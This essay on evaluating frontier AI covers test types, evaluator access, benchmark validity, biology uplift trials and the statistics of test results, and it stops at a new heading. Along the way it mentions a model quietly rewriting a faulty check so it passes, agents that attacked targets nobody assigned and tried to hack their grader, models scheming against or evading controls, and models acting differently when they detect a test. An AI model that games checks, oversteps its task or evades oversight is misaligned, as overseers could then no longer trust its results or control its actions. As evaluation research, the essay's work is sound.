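# Evidence Standards, Evaluations and Public Trust in Frontier AI Governance

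## What evaluations are and what they are asked to decide

When an AI company finishes training a new model, its managers have to decide whether to release it, to whom, and with what restrictions. Government officials may have to decide whether to object, or whether to use the model in their own departments. To decide well, these people would want to know at least the following:

- what the model can do when a skilled user gets the most out of it, including things that could cause serious harm;
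- how much that adds to what people can already do with a search engine or an older model;
- how the model tends to behave when its instructions leave it room, especially when it works for hours without supervision;
- whether the safeguards around it hold up against someone who wants to get past them;
- how far to rely on the answers, given who produced them and how much time they had.

Developers train a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to predict the next word of a text. *Why Evaluate Large Language Models?*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, points out that researchers cannot easily predict which tasks such a model will then be able to do. They cannot work this out from the model's design, so they have to test it. An evaluation is a structured test or study of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it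 from doing. Many evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that people can compare models.

Most of the argument about evaluations concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models and systems at a given time. A model is the trained network, and a system is the model together with the tools, instructions and safeguards around it. The frontier changes as new models appear, so evaluators have had to decide what to include. An evaluator interviewed for Asterisk's *Crash Testing GPT-4*, about OpenAI's 2023 model, did not worry about anything smaller than GPT-4. The British government's AI Security Institute explains in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that it picked systems likely to match or beat the best existing ones, using the amount of computing in a model's training as a rough guide. It acknowledged that this could miss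 other systems that pose a risk.

### Capability, tendency and safeguards

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. One common format is the "capture the flag" challenge, in which testers hide a short piece of text, the flag, in a practice computer system, then give the model some tools and tell it to find the flag. A model that succeeds has broken into only a practice system. Scoring is automatic, since the model either returns the right text or does not.

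A tendency evaluation (researchers often say "propensity") measures what a model does when it has a choice. Testers might ask a model to repair a small program and make sure that it passes ten checks, one of which is faulty and can never pass. The model can report the faulty check or quietly rewrite it so that it passes. Both take some programming skill, so testers learn something about the model's conduct but little about its ability.

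A safeguards evaluation measures how well the protections around a model work. Suppose a shop instructs its customer-service assistant never to give out a certain discount code. Testers try to get the code through flattery, role-play or posing as the manager. If they get it, the safeguard has failed, however capable or well-behaved the model is otherwise.

Decision-makers can make serious mistakes if they confuse evidence about a model's abilities, its safeguards and its tendencies. A model's refusal to help with a dangerous task is evidence about its safeguards, but little evidence of whether it has the ability to help. The AI Security Institute notes that testers therefore sometimes have to break the safeguards to find out what the model can do. Weak safeguards matter less if a model plainly lacks a dangerous ability. If it has the ability, the case for release has to rest on its safeguards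 and tendencies, which are harder to test.

Methods also vary, mostly in cost. Automated question sets are the cheapest, and another language model marks the answers using a rubric written by experts. Agent tests, which give the model tools and a task with many steps, cost more. In expert red teaming, specialists probe the model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards, usually trying each scenario only once. Uplift studies compare people who have AI help with people who don't, so they come closest to measuring what a model adds in the world.

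The institute planned to arrange these in tiers, with a worrying result in a lighter tier triggering a heavier one. It estimated that automated tests would take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. Tests with substantial manual work would take one to two weeks, and full red teaming or an uplift study would take several weeks. It left open how far a lighter test can substitute for a heavier one. This matters because if the lighter test misses a danger, nobody runs the heavier one. It matters more when time is short. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) described outside testers who in some cases had days where they once had weeks. By the institute's estimates, a few days would leave time for little beyond the automated tests.

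### Who tests, and what they publish

Developers publish three kinds of document that outsiders rely on. A safety framework sets out the safeguards a company will apply and the decisions it will make before going further if it finds certain capabilities or risks in a model. A system card, which some companies call a "model card", is released with a particular model and describes how the company tested it and what it found. A risk report is a periodic assessment of the risks from a company's models, with supporting evidence.

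The developer writes all of these about itself. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, acknowledged the limits of this in September 2026. He noted that his company's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, then wrote, "We are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

Third-party evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test its models or examine its practices. They can choose which risks to look at and check a company's reasoning as well as its model. When METR, one such organisation, reviewed a pilot risk report from Anthropic in 2025, the company gave it existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees, none of which the public could see.

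The main actors are these:

- The developers, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, train the models, test them first and decide whether to release them.
- METR, an American nonprofit, studies what models can do on their own, assesses companies' risks and investigates incidents.
- Apollo Research, which Apollo Research (2024) described as an evaluation organisation then one year old, concentrates on scheming, meaning models that covertly subvert their developers in pursuit of unintended goals.
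- The UK AI Security Institute, a government body known until February 2025 as the AI Safety Institute, tests models before and after release.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with companies; it now has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).
- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the rules that the EU's AI Act lays down for general-purpose models, and so has the force of law behind it.

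The American centre is the least settled of these. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in 2025. On September 29, 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and by November the centre had its present name. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the centre's staff had also recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), adds that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. The centre can still inform officials, but it gives the public very little to judge by.

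### From voluntary tests to access like an employee's

The present arrangements go back to 2023. In July, seven American companies promised the White House they would test their models before release, partly with independent experts. In October, President Biden signed an executive order on AI and, TIME reported, said companies must tell the government about their large systems and share independent test results. In November, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, leading developers agreed to let governments test their next models. The UK institute began work the same month.

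At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies committed to publishing safety frameworks. The American institute signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that summer, and in November the government institutes formed an international network. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and one after another the British institute, the American one and the network dropped the word "safety" from their names. Testing continued, and in the United States it remained voluntary. CAISI, as the American institute is now called, added agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, and in June 2026 Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary framework for government tests of frontier models, according to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site.

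During these years, outside evaluators made modest claims for their work. METR explained in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Its main weakness was access, since until recently outside evaluators often received only the finished model, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is not enough, for several reasons. Some of the gravest dangers may arise earlier, while a company is using an unreleased model internally, and many depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model.

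In 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program grading their performance. Apollo argues that no test of a finished model could have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) cited the same incident when he committed Anthropic, on September 12, to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that the company keeps to its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains models and the resulting models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same pledge that day. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety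 Accord*, reports that six companies and President Trump signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight on September 29.

The promises have begun to take effect, unevenly. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive such access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls. Its access has agreed limits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fall short of what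 Altman had pledged.

### From a result to trust

Even full access would only give an evaluator the evidence. A test result then has to support a claim, someone has to compare that claim with a threshold, and the comparison has to lead to a decision, which the public may or may not trust.

In an invented example, a model finds the flag in 16 of 20 practice break-ins. Taken alone, this result describes only those 20 exercises. The company might then claim that the model could, or could not, help an amateur break into a real firm's network. The AI Security Institute wrote that nobody can translate evaluation results into assessments of risk without risk modelling, which means working out how an ability could lead to harm. The result could overstate the model's ability to break into real systems if the practice ones are easier, or understate it if the testers failed to bring out the model's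 full ability. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) would organise outside assessment around the step from results to claims, with developers stating their safety claims and evaluators trying to verify or falsify them.

In *Early lessons*, written before its name change in February 2025, the UK institute judged the science "too nascent" for independent evaluations to certify that a model is safe. It saw evaluations as snapshots of a system's abilities and weaknesses, useful for checking companies' claims and pushing them to do better.

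It is unclear whether the institute still holds that view. The nearest later statement is the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which reports on a 2025 meeting of the international network in San Diego. It does not mention certification. It records agreement on fairly basic matters, such as deciding in advance what an evaluation is for and including estimates of uncertainty, and acknowledges that the field has yet to settle on best practice for testing whole systems as opposed to models. A field at that stage is probably not ready to issue safety certificates. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, the work of more than a hundred experts, supports this conclusion. According to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, the report found that current evaluation techniques often fail to predict how a model performs in the real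 world.

A threshold sets how much is too much. The UK institute aimed to tie each threshold to a set of evaluations and to define beforehand which results would count as crossing it. In an early example, from the interview in Asterisk, the evaluator's threshold was whether a model could plausibly replicate itself without human help, assuming no one resisted. A developer whose model was above that threshold would need some other argument for its safety before building anything larger. In the invented case, the company's framework might set the threshold at useful help to amateurs and require extra safeguards beyond it.

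After an evaluation, someone has to decide whether to release the model, release it with restrictions, delay it, or withhold it. Nothing guarantees that the decision will follow the evidence. Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether the company that built it will withhold it at signs of trouble, either by choice or because the law requires it.

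Trust is the last step and the one people most often take for granted. The AI Security Institute wrote that independent testing supports public confidence by removing real or perceived conflicts of interest. That may be true, but it is a claim about people, and no test of a model can establish it. Trust also differs from trustworthiness, which is the competence, honesty and reliability that would warrant trust, and a company can have either without the other. A Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from September 17 to 20, 2026, in the week after Amodei's and Altman's pledges, found that some 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). The figure does not show how many of them had heard of the pledges, or would have felt differently if they had.

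## Whether a test measures what a decision needs to know

In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on questions about laboratory problems in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). Companies and officials deciding how tightly to guard such a model needed to know whether an untrained person could use it to do dangerous work in a real laboratory, which the test did not measure. The score makes that more plausible, but a model that answers written questions well could still be poor at guiding a beginner through weeks of practical work.

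Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the claim that someone draws from a test result. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measurement to Meaning* that validity depends on the claim as well as the test, so the same score can support one claim well and another badly. They take this view from psychology and quote Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

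Testers can directly measure some things, such as accuracy on textbook algebra questions, but can only infer abstract qualities such as reasoning. The further a claim goes beyond what testers measured, the more evidence it needs.

*Validating Claims About AI* (2025), the Stanford policy brief based on the paper, uses GPQA as an example. GPQA is a benchmark of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, on which experts with PhDs score only 65%. A high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer questions of this kind. The claim that it can answer specialist questions across the sciences needs more evidence, because GPQA covers three subjects in one format. A high score does little to support the claim that the model has general graduate-level reasoning, although AI companies have used GPQA scores to suggest something like it.

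### From exam questions to a novice in a laboratory

Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish five types of validity. Each exposes a different weakness in the inference from "the model answers expert biology questions" to "the model helps a novice do dangerous work".

Content validity is how well a test covers the work it is meant to represent. Written questions can cover facts and troubleshooting, but practical work also involves obtaining materials, handling equipment and noticing that an experiment has gone wrong. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, partly closes this gap with 100 routine tasks in which a model has to interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI made the benchmark because everyday lab work is full of failed experiments and ambiguous images, which benchmarks built from the figures in scientific papers may miss. However,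 it still tests a model rather than a person using one.

A test has criterion validity if its scores track an outcome that people already accept as the standard. Salaudeen and colleagues consider this the most important type of validity when testers measure one thing and make a claim about another measurable thing, as they do here. The natural standard would be how often novices succeed in a laboratory. Researchers would need laboratory results for several models with different benchmark scores, showing that novices do better with the higher-scoring models. This gets harder as models improve, because scores bunch together near the top and leave little variation to compare.

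If the claim is instead about an abstract ability, such as teaching a beginner a difficult procedure, the main concern is construct validity, or whether the test measures that ability at all. A model might do well by recalling published text or by being good at multiple-choice tests. To rule this out, researchers would check that the parts of the test relate to each other as expected, that the score agrees with other measures of teaching ability (such as expert ratings of the model's explanations), and that the score doesn't simply track something unrelated, such as memory.

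External validity is whether a result holds for other people and settings. Experts write the questions in these benchmarks in technical language, but a novice may not know what to ask and may not recognise a wrong answer. The testers had also switched off some of the model's safeguards, while the novice may be using a public version that still has them.

The last type, consequential validity, concerns what happens when people act on the score. If officials treat a high biology score as proof of danger, companies may block useful answers to students and scientists for little gain in safety. If officials treat a low score as proof of safety, they may get a false sense of security. The policy brief notes that the EU's AI Act already refers to benchmarks in its rules for classifying models by risk, so a score can determine which obligations a company has.

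### How often benchmark designers check

The people who design a benchmark could answer many of these questions when they publish it. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, looked at how often they do. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, the earliest from 2018 and the latest from 2024. After searching for papers that introduced language-model benchmarks and discarding the irrelevant ones, they had 445, which 29 experts read and coded against a common set of questions. They found that:

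- 53.4% of the papers presented evidence that the benchmark measured what its designers wanted to measure;
- 78.2% defined the ability in question, but nearly half of those definitions were contested;
- 31.2% compared the results with a more realistic setting;
- 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models;
- fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

The first figure includes weak evidence, since the reviewers' examples include designers merely suggesting that their design captured users' intentions better. The reviewers also describe how a test that seems sensible can mislead. If designers reuse questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators, the examiners will have picked numbers that are easy to work with. A high score then doesn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers, which are harder for language models.

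These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers read each of 46 papers, and they agreed only moderately well. The sample also leaves out tests that companies build for their own use and never submit to a conference, including many tests for dangerous abilities. Those tests could be better or worse than the ones in the sample. Still, an official who receives a benchmark score shouldn't assume that somebody has already checked what it predicts.

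### Testing the inference directly

An uplift study avoids much of this problem by measuring what people manage to do with and without AI help. The control group, which works without AI, usually has internet access because the study measures what AI adds to the resources people already have.

In a randomised controlled trial, researchers randomly choose which participants get the AI. If participants chose for themselves, the more motivated ones might pick the AI, and researchers could mistake the effect of their motivation for uplift. With random assignment and enough people, the two groups should be similar in talent, motivation and experience, so the AI is the likely cause of any large difference between them. The researchers also need to define success beforehand, because otherwise they could measure twenty outcomes and report only the best one.

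*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several problems particular to trials of AI, including control participants who secretly use AI and companies that update a model partway through the trial. It also advises treating a single trial as evidence about one configuration of people, task and model, not about AI in general.

The research group Active Site, working with METR and others, ran the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a laboratory for four hours a day on five tasks that together imitated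 the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

All 153 participants received safety training and a four-hour course on using language models, but no instructions for the tasks. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to a group that could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off. The other 76 could use only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group they came from.

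The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed them. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval (a range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 0.24 to 2.62.

Other measures, however, favored the AI group. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues split the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group was ahead on 21 of them. Using a statistical model that pooled all five tasks, they also estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had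 registered in advance. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, according to a METR post by one of its co-authors. He thinks finding people who can run such trials is a bigger obstacle to doing more of them than money, since by his figures one leading biology benchmark cost even more, at $2.9 million. Time is also a problem, because four new frontier models came out while the trial was under way.

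### Why the trial leaves uplift open

If a result isn't statistically significant, chance could easily have produced it even if AI had no effect, but this doesn't show that AI had none. The interval in the Active Site trial runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are reasonably compatible with AI cutting novices' success to about a quarter, leaving it unchanged, or more than doubling it.

The range is so wide because only nine people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. The actual rates were much lower, and they calculated afterwards that, at those rates, a trial of this size had about a 36% chance of detecting the effect if AI had doubled the odds of success.

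The trial is stronger evidence that novices find this work very hard, with or without AI, than it is about how much the AI helped. Before it ended, experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) forecast that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would succeed. Both figures were too high, the second by a factor of five. But the forecast ratio between the groups, a little over two, lies inside the trial's interval for that ratio.

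Estimating how much a given effect would add to the risk requires a further inference, which can only be based on expert judgement. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters said they would associate a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

### Old models and the argument about skill

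The trial tested help from models that are now more than a year old. How much their age matters depends on why the novices failed. One common explanation was that they lacked tacit knowledge, which people acquire only through practice. Better models might not help much with that, but if the novices failed because the models gave bad advice, each new release could reduce the problem.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the think tank RAND, re-examines the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. It focuses on one task in which people had to choose materials at a computer before doing the practical work. By the original count, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials, yet only 12 completed the task, which looked like a failure of hands-on skill.

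However, many of the 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones. According to the notebooks, 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 of them did. On this reading, the success rate at the practical step was as high as 41%, about double the original figure. The models had often given incorrect advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. They conclude that a new trial could find more uplift, though confirming this would require running one.

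*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), from SecureBio, argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so it is risky to count on inexperience as a defence. The argument is based on about sixty years of combined laboratory experience, not on an experiment.

In the Active Site trial, more than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people normally learn it from a mentor. But 144 of the 153 participants failed to complete the core sequence, even with a fully equipped laboratory and some of the real difficulties removed. Basic skills seem to be easier to pick up than many people assumed, but putting them together is still hard. I expect better advice to help most where decisions are made at a computer, and less where people have to learn by doing.

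### Studies that stop at an answer or a plan

Some studies have found much larger effects, but they measured something else. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on biology problems solved on a computer, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts without AI on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores.

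The study was small and only partly randomised. Ten participants alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order, while each of the other 47 worked in only one condition. A more important limitation is that the study measured accuracy on benchmark questions. It is good evidence that novices can get expert-level answers from a model, but it does not show whether those answers would help them in a laboratory. AI models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices often did not get the full benefit of the models' abilities.

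Two newer studies had novices write plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports one of them, a study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. Some participants planned with a model from the start, some planned without one, and some wrote a plan first and then revised it with the model. Experts who didn't know who had used the model graded the plans. Some model-assisted plans received ratings equivalent to expert instruction, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only in the radiological domain. So even when a model gives expert-level instruction, people using it may not do measurably better than people with a search engine.

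In the other study, reported in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Reflection, an AI developer, compared its own model with an existing one, Kimi K3, rather than with the internet. That comparison suits a decision about what one more release would add, but it can't show how much AI helps overall. Reflection acknowledges that the study was small, covered only one pathogen and involved no laboratory work, and that its results were not statistically significant. Its laboratory trials for more capable models are at an early stage.

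The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026) advises against comparing uplift estimates from such different kinds of study. It recommends measuring separately how far AI helps people find information, plan, troubleshoot, carry out the physical work and recover from failure. On that approach, the fourfold gain in accuracy and the unclear laboratory result are compatible because they concern different parts of the job, and neither should be taken as the true size of the uplift.

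### What each kind of evidence can support

A benchmark can support claims about what a model knows and how it compares with other models, and testers can repeat it cheaply for every release. Until recently, a low score could also support a claim of safety, because a model that knew much less than a specialist was unlikely to turn a beginner into one. METR's post notes that models now beat experts on most biology benchmarks, so companies can no longer rely on that argument. A high score is a good reason to test further, but it is a poor estimate of how much the model would help anyone.

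An expert red-team exercise can prove that a model is able to produce a complete and accurate dangerous plan, since one success is enough. A failure proves much less, because another tester might have succeeded. Gupta and colleagues value red teaming for finding such cases, but point out that by itself it can't show whether a model helps non-experts in general more than public tools do. RAND tried to address this in an early exercise by randomly giving some of its 15 teams a language model as well as the internet. It found no significant difference between the plans of teams with and without a model, but 15 teams are too few to rule out a modest difference.

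A controlled trial can support the claim that a model caused a change in what participants achieved at a particular task. METR's author calls trials perhaps "first among equals" but warns against using them alone. Trials measure a model's ability together with the participants' skill in using it, and 40% of the Active Site trial's AI group never uploaded an image. More practised users might have got more help. A trial with novices also does not establish how much AI helps trained people. The September review suggests that organised groups could turn better information into real capacity by pooling skills and equipment, and that even modest help could matter a great deal to a well-resourced state programme.

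None of these methods shows what happens once many people are using a model in their own ways. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) compares the missing evidence to epidemiology, which follows effects across a population over time. Companies and researchers could collect this evidence on everyday uses after a model is released, but to collect it on biological attacks they would have to wait for people to attempt one. Decisions about that risk will therefore have to rely on substitutes such as the Active Site trial, preferably repeated with current models and enough participants to detect a moderate effect.

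## How much certainty a test result gives

Suppose a company has promised extra safeguards for any model that can complete at least half of all hacking tasks of a certain kind. Its testers pick 100 of these tasks, and the new model completes 44. The company wants to report that the model is below the threshold. But if the testers had picked another 100 tasks, the model might have completed 39 of them, or 52.

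The standard error is a measure of how much a result would typically vary if the testers repeated the exercise with new tasks. For a success rate p on n independent tasks, it is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.44 and n = 100, the standard error is about five percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the result, so here it runs from about 34% to 54%. The 50% threshold lies inside this interval, so the test can't show whether the model has crossed it.

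The company might argue that it only needs to rule out high values and can therefore use a one-sided 95% bound, which lies 1.645 standard errors above the result. That bound is about 52%, still over the 50% threshold. The model would have to score about 41% or lower, since a score of 41% puts the bound at 49.1% and a score of 42% puts it at 50.1%. If the model kept scoring 44%, the testers would need about 190 tasks to rule out 50%. Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many tasks.

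Small tests give much less certain results. For the invented model that found the flag in 16 of 20 practice break-ins, an exact calculation gives an interval from 56% to 94%.

Companies also compare models, for example to argue that a new one is no more dangerous than one already on sale. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an invented example in which two models score 83.6% and 86.7% on the same 164 programming questions. If testers treat the two scores as separate results, the margin of error on the difference is nearly nine points. If they compare the models question by question, the margin falls to about four points, because both models tend to get the same questions wrong. Even then, the three-point gap could be due to chance.

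### Related tasks and repeated runs

The formula assumes that tasks are independent, but in many tests they aren't. Suppose the 100 hacking tasks are split across 20 practice networks, with five tasks in each, and a model completes all five if it gets into the network and none if it doesn't. The testers then have 20 independent results instead of 100, so a score of 45 would have an interval from about 23% to 67%.

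Real benchmarks fall between these extremes. Miller, who works at Anthropic, calculated the effect using the company's models. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and allowing for this grouping made the standard error three times as large. The questions gave only as much information as about 1,000 independent ones. On another reading test, RACE-H, the same adjustment raised the standard error by just 10%. Testers can't guess the size of the effect from a test's format, so they have to calculate it.

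Running the same task several times can also make a result look more precise than it is. A model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, and averaging over several runs removes some of this randomness, but not the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. In an example from Miller, where question difficulty is spread evenly, running each question six times cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by five ninths, and no number of runs could cut it by more than two thirds. In that example, a tester who counted 100 tasks with six runs each as 600 independent results would report an interval about 40% too narrow.

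METR runs each task six times in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and the results give a sense of how much repetition helps in practice. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it solved the mixed ones half the time, repeated runs could remove at most a third of the variance, so adding new tasks would help more.

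The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that houses CAISI, issued guidance on these problems in 2026. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) shows evaluators how to separate the sources of variation in a result and estimate how difficult each task is. According to Executive Gov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, the guidance also separates accuracy on a benchmark from other measures of performance often confused with it. The difference affects the error bars. If a company only wants to know how well a model does on the 100 tasks in a benchmark, the choice of tasks adds no uncertainty. But a safety threshold nearly always concerns a wider class of tasks that the 100 represent, so the choice of tasks does add uncertainty.

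None of this is compulsory. NIST acknowledged in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge". NIST also used it to invite comments on a separate draft document until the end of March.

### When the grader is wrong

Error bars are also reliable only if each attempt was marked correctly. Suppose the model completed 44 of the 100 tasks, but the grader wrongly passed one in eight of its 56 failures. The reported score is then 51, on the other side of the threshold. Adding tasks won't fix this, because it only narrows the interval around the wrong score.

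METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag runs in which a model may have passed by cheating, and several people then review those runs. It has also found that agents do substantially worse when graders judge the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic check, so the choice of grader can change the result even if every grader is careful.

One way to test graders is to have two of them mark the same work and see how often they agree. Raw agreement can be misleading, because two graders who each pass 95% of runs at random will still agree about 90% of the time. Statisticians therefore use measures such as Cohen's kappa, which divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Kappa is 0 when graders agree only as often as expected by chance, and 1 when they always agree.

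*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, August 2026) argues that research on AI agents neglects such checks. In a survey of 55 papers on evaluating agents and on grading, 26 reported no measure of agreement corrected for chance. The paper also cites an experiment in which a grader that searched for matching text agreed with human markers barely more than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.049. A single language model reached 0.567, and the two humans reached 0.835 with each other.

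The count of 26 is fairly solid because Caban and three language models coded the papers separately and agreed well on which measure, if any, each paper reported. The estimate that about 80% of the papers used an unsuitable or incomplete measure, or none, is much less certain. The four coders' estimates ranged from 61% to 84%. Caban also chose the papers to illustrate different kinds of failure, so they are not a fair sample of the field.

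Many agent benchmarks check answers with a fixed program, so they have no second grader and don't need to report an agreement statistic. These programs still make mistakes. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of one set of airline-booking tasks. To catch such errors, people have to inspect a sample of the graded runs.

Caban also offers a formula in which the validity of a whole test is at most the product of the validity of its tasks, its simulated users and its grading. If these lose 30%, 20% and 25%, at most 42% remains. Caban presents the formula as a heuristic, not a theorem, and it is a useful warning that errors can build up. But the three quantities measure different things, and it isn't clear what their product means. Caban also could not put a number on the grading term for any of the benchmarks examined.

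Caban's practical proposal, which is better than the formula, is to require an agreement score of at least 0.80 before anyone uses a grader's marks to decide on deployment. Asking for the score is reasonable, but a grader that misses dangerous successes can have the same score as one that raises false alarms, and safety decisions depend on the difference. Evaluators would do better to publish both error rates, measured against careful human marking, along with the agreement score.

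### What a clean record can prove

Safety claims often concern rare failures. Testers might try 300 times to get a customer-service assistant to reveal a secret code and never succeed. The standard error formula is useless here because an observed failure rate of zero gives a standard error of zero, as if the safeguard could never fail.

A better approach is to ask how high the true failure rate could be without making a clean record very unlikely. If each trial fails with probability q, the chance that n independent trials all go well is (1 − q)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound, set this equal to 5%:

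(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When q is small, ln(1 − q) is very close to −q, so nq is about 3 and

q ≈ 3/n

Under the statistical rule of three, testers who see no failures in 300 trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no more than about 1%. A single failure would raise that bound to about 1.6%.

A bound of 1% is not very reassuring for a model that people use millions of times a day, since it allows 10,000 failures per million uses. To lower the bound to one in a million, testers would need about three million trials without a failure, or about 3,000 times the roughly 1,000 runs in METR's usual evaluation. They would also need a nearly perfect grader, because the bound doubles if the grader detects only half of all failures.

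METR gives similar reasons for not reporting the length of task that a model can complete 99% of the time. Measuring this would require many more tasks, the tasks would have to be very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

Even three million trials would cover only conditions like those tested. The calculation treats the trials as a random sample of future use, which testers can rarely arrange. If every trial was a short conversation in English, the bound doesn't apply to long conversations or other languages. It also may not hold if the company updates the model or gives it new tools, or if the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

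Attackers are a particular problem because they don't choose their inputs at random. They look for whatever works, share it and try again. Even an attacker who did choose at random would have about a 95% chance of getting past a safeguard at least once in 300 attempts if it failed 1% of the time. For rare and severe failures, testers therefore need some reason beyond the clean record to believe that the safeguard will hold, such as an understanding of how it works or a second safeguard that fails for different reasons.

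### When models solve nearly every task

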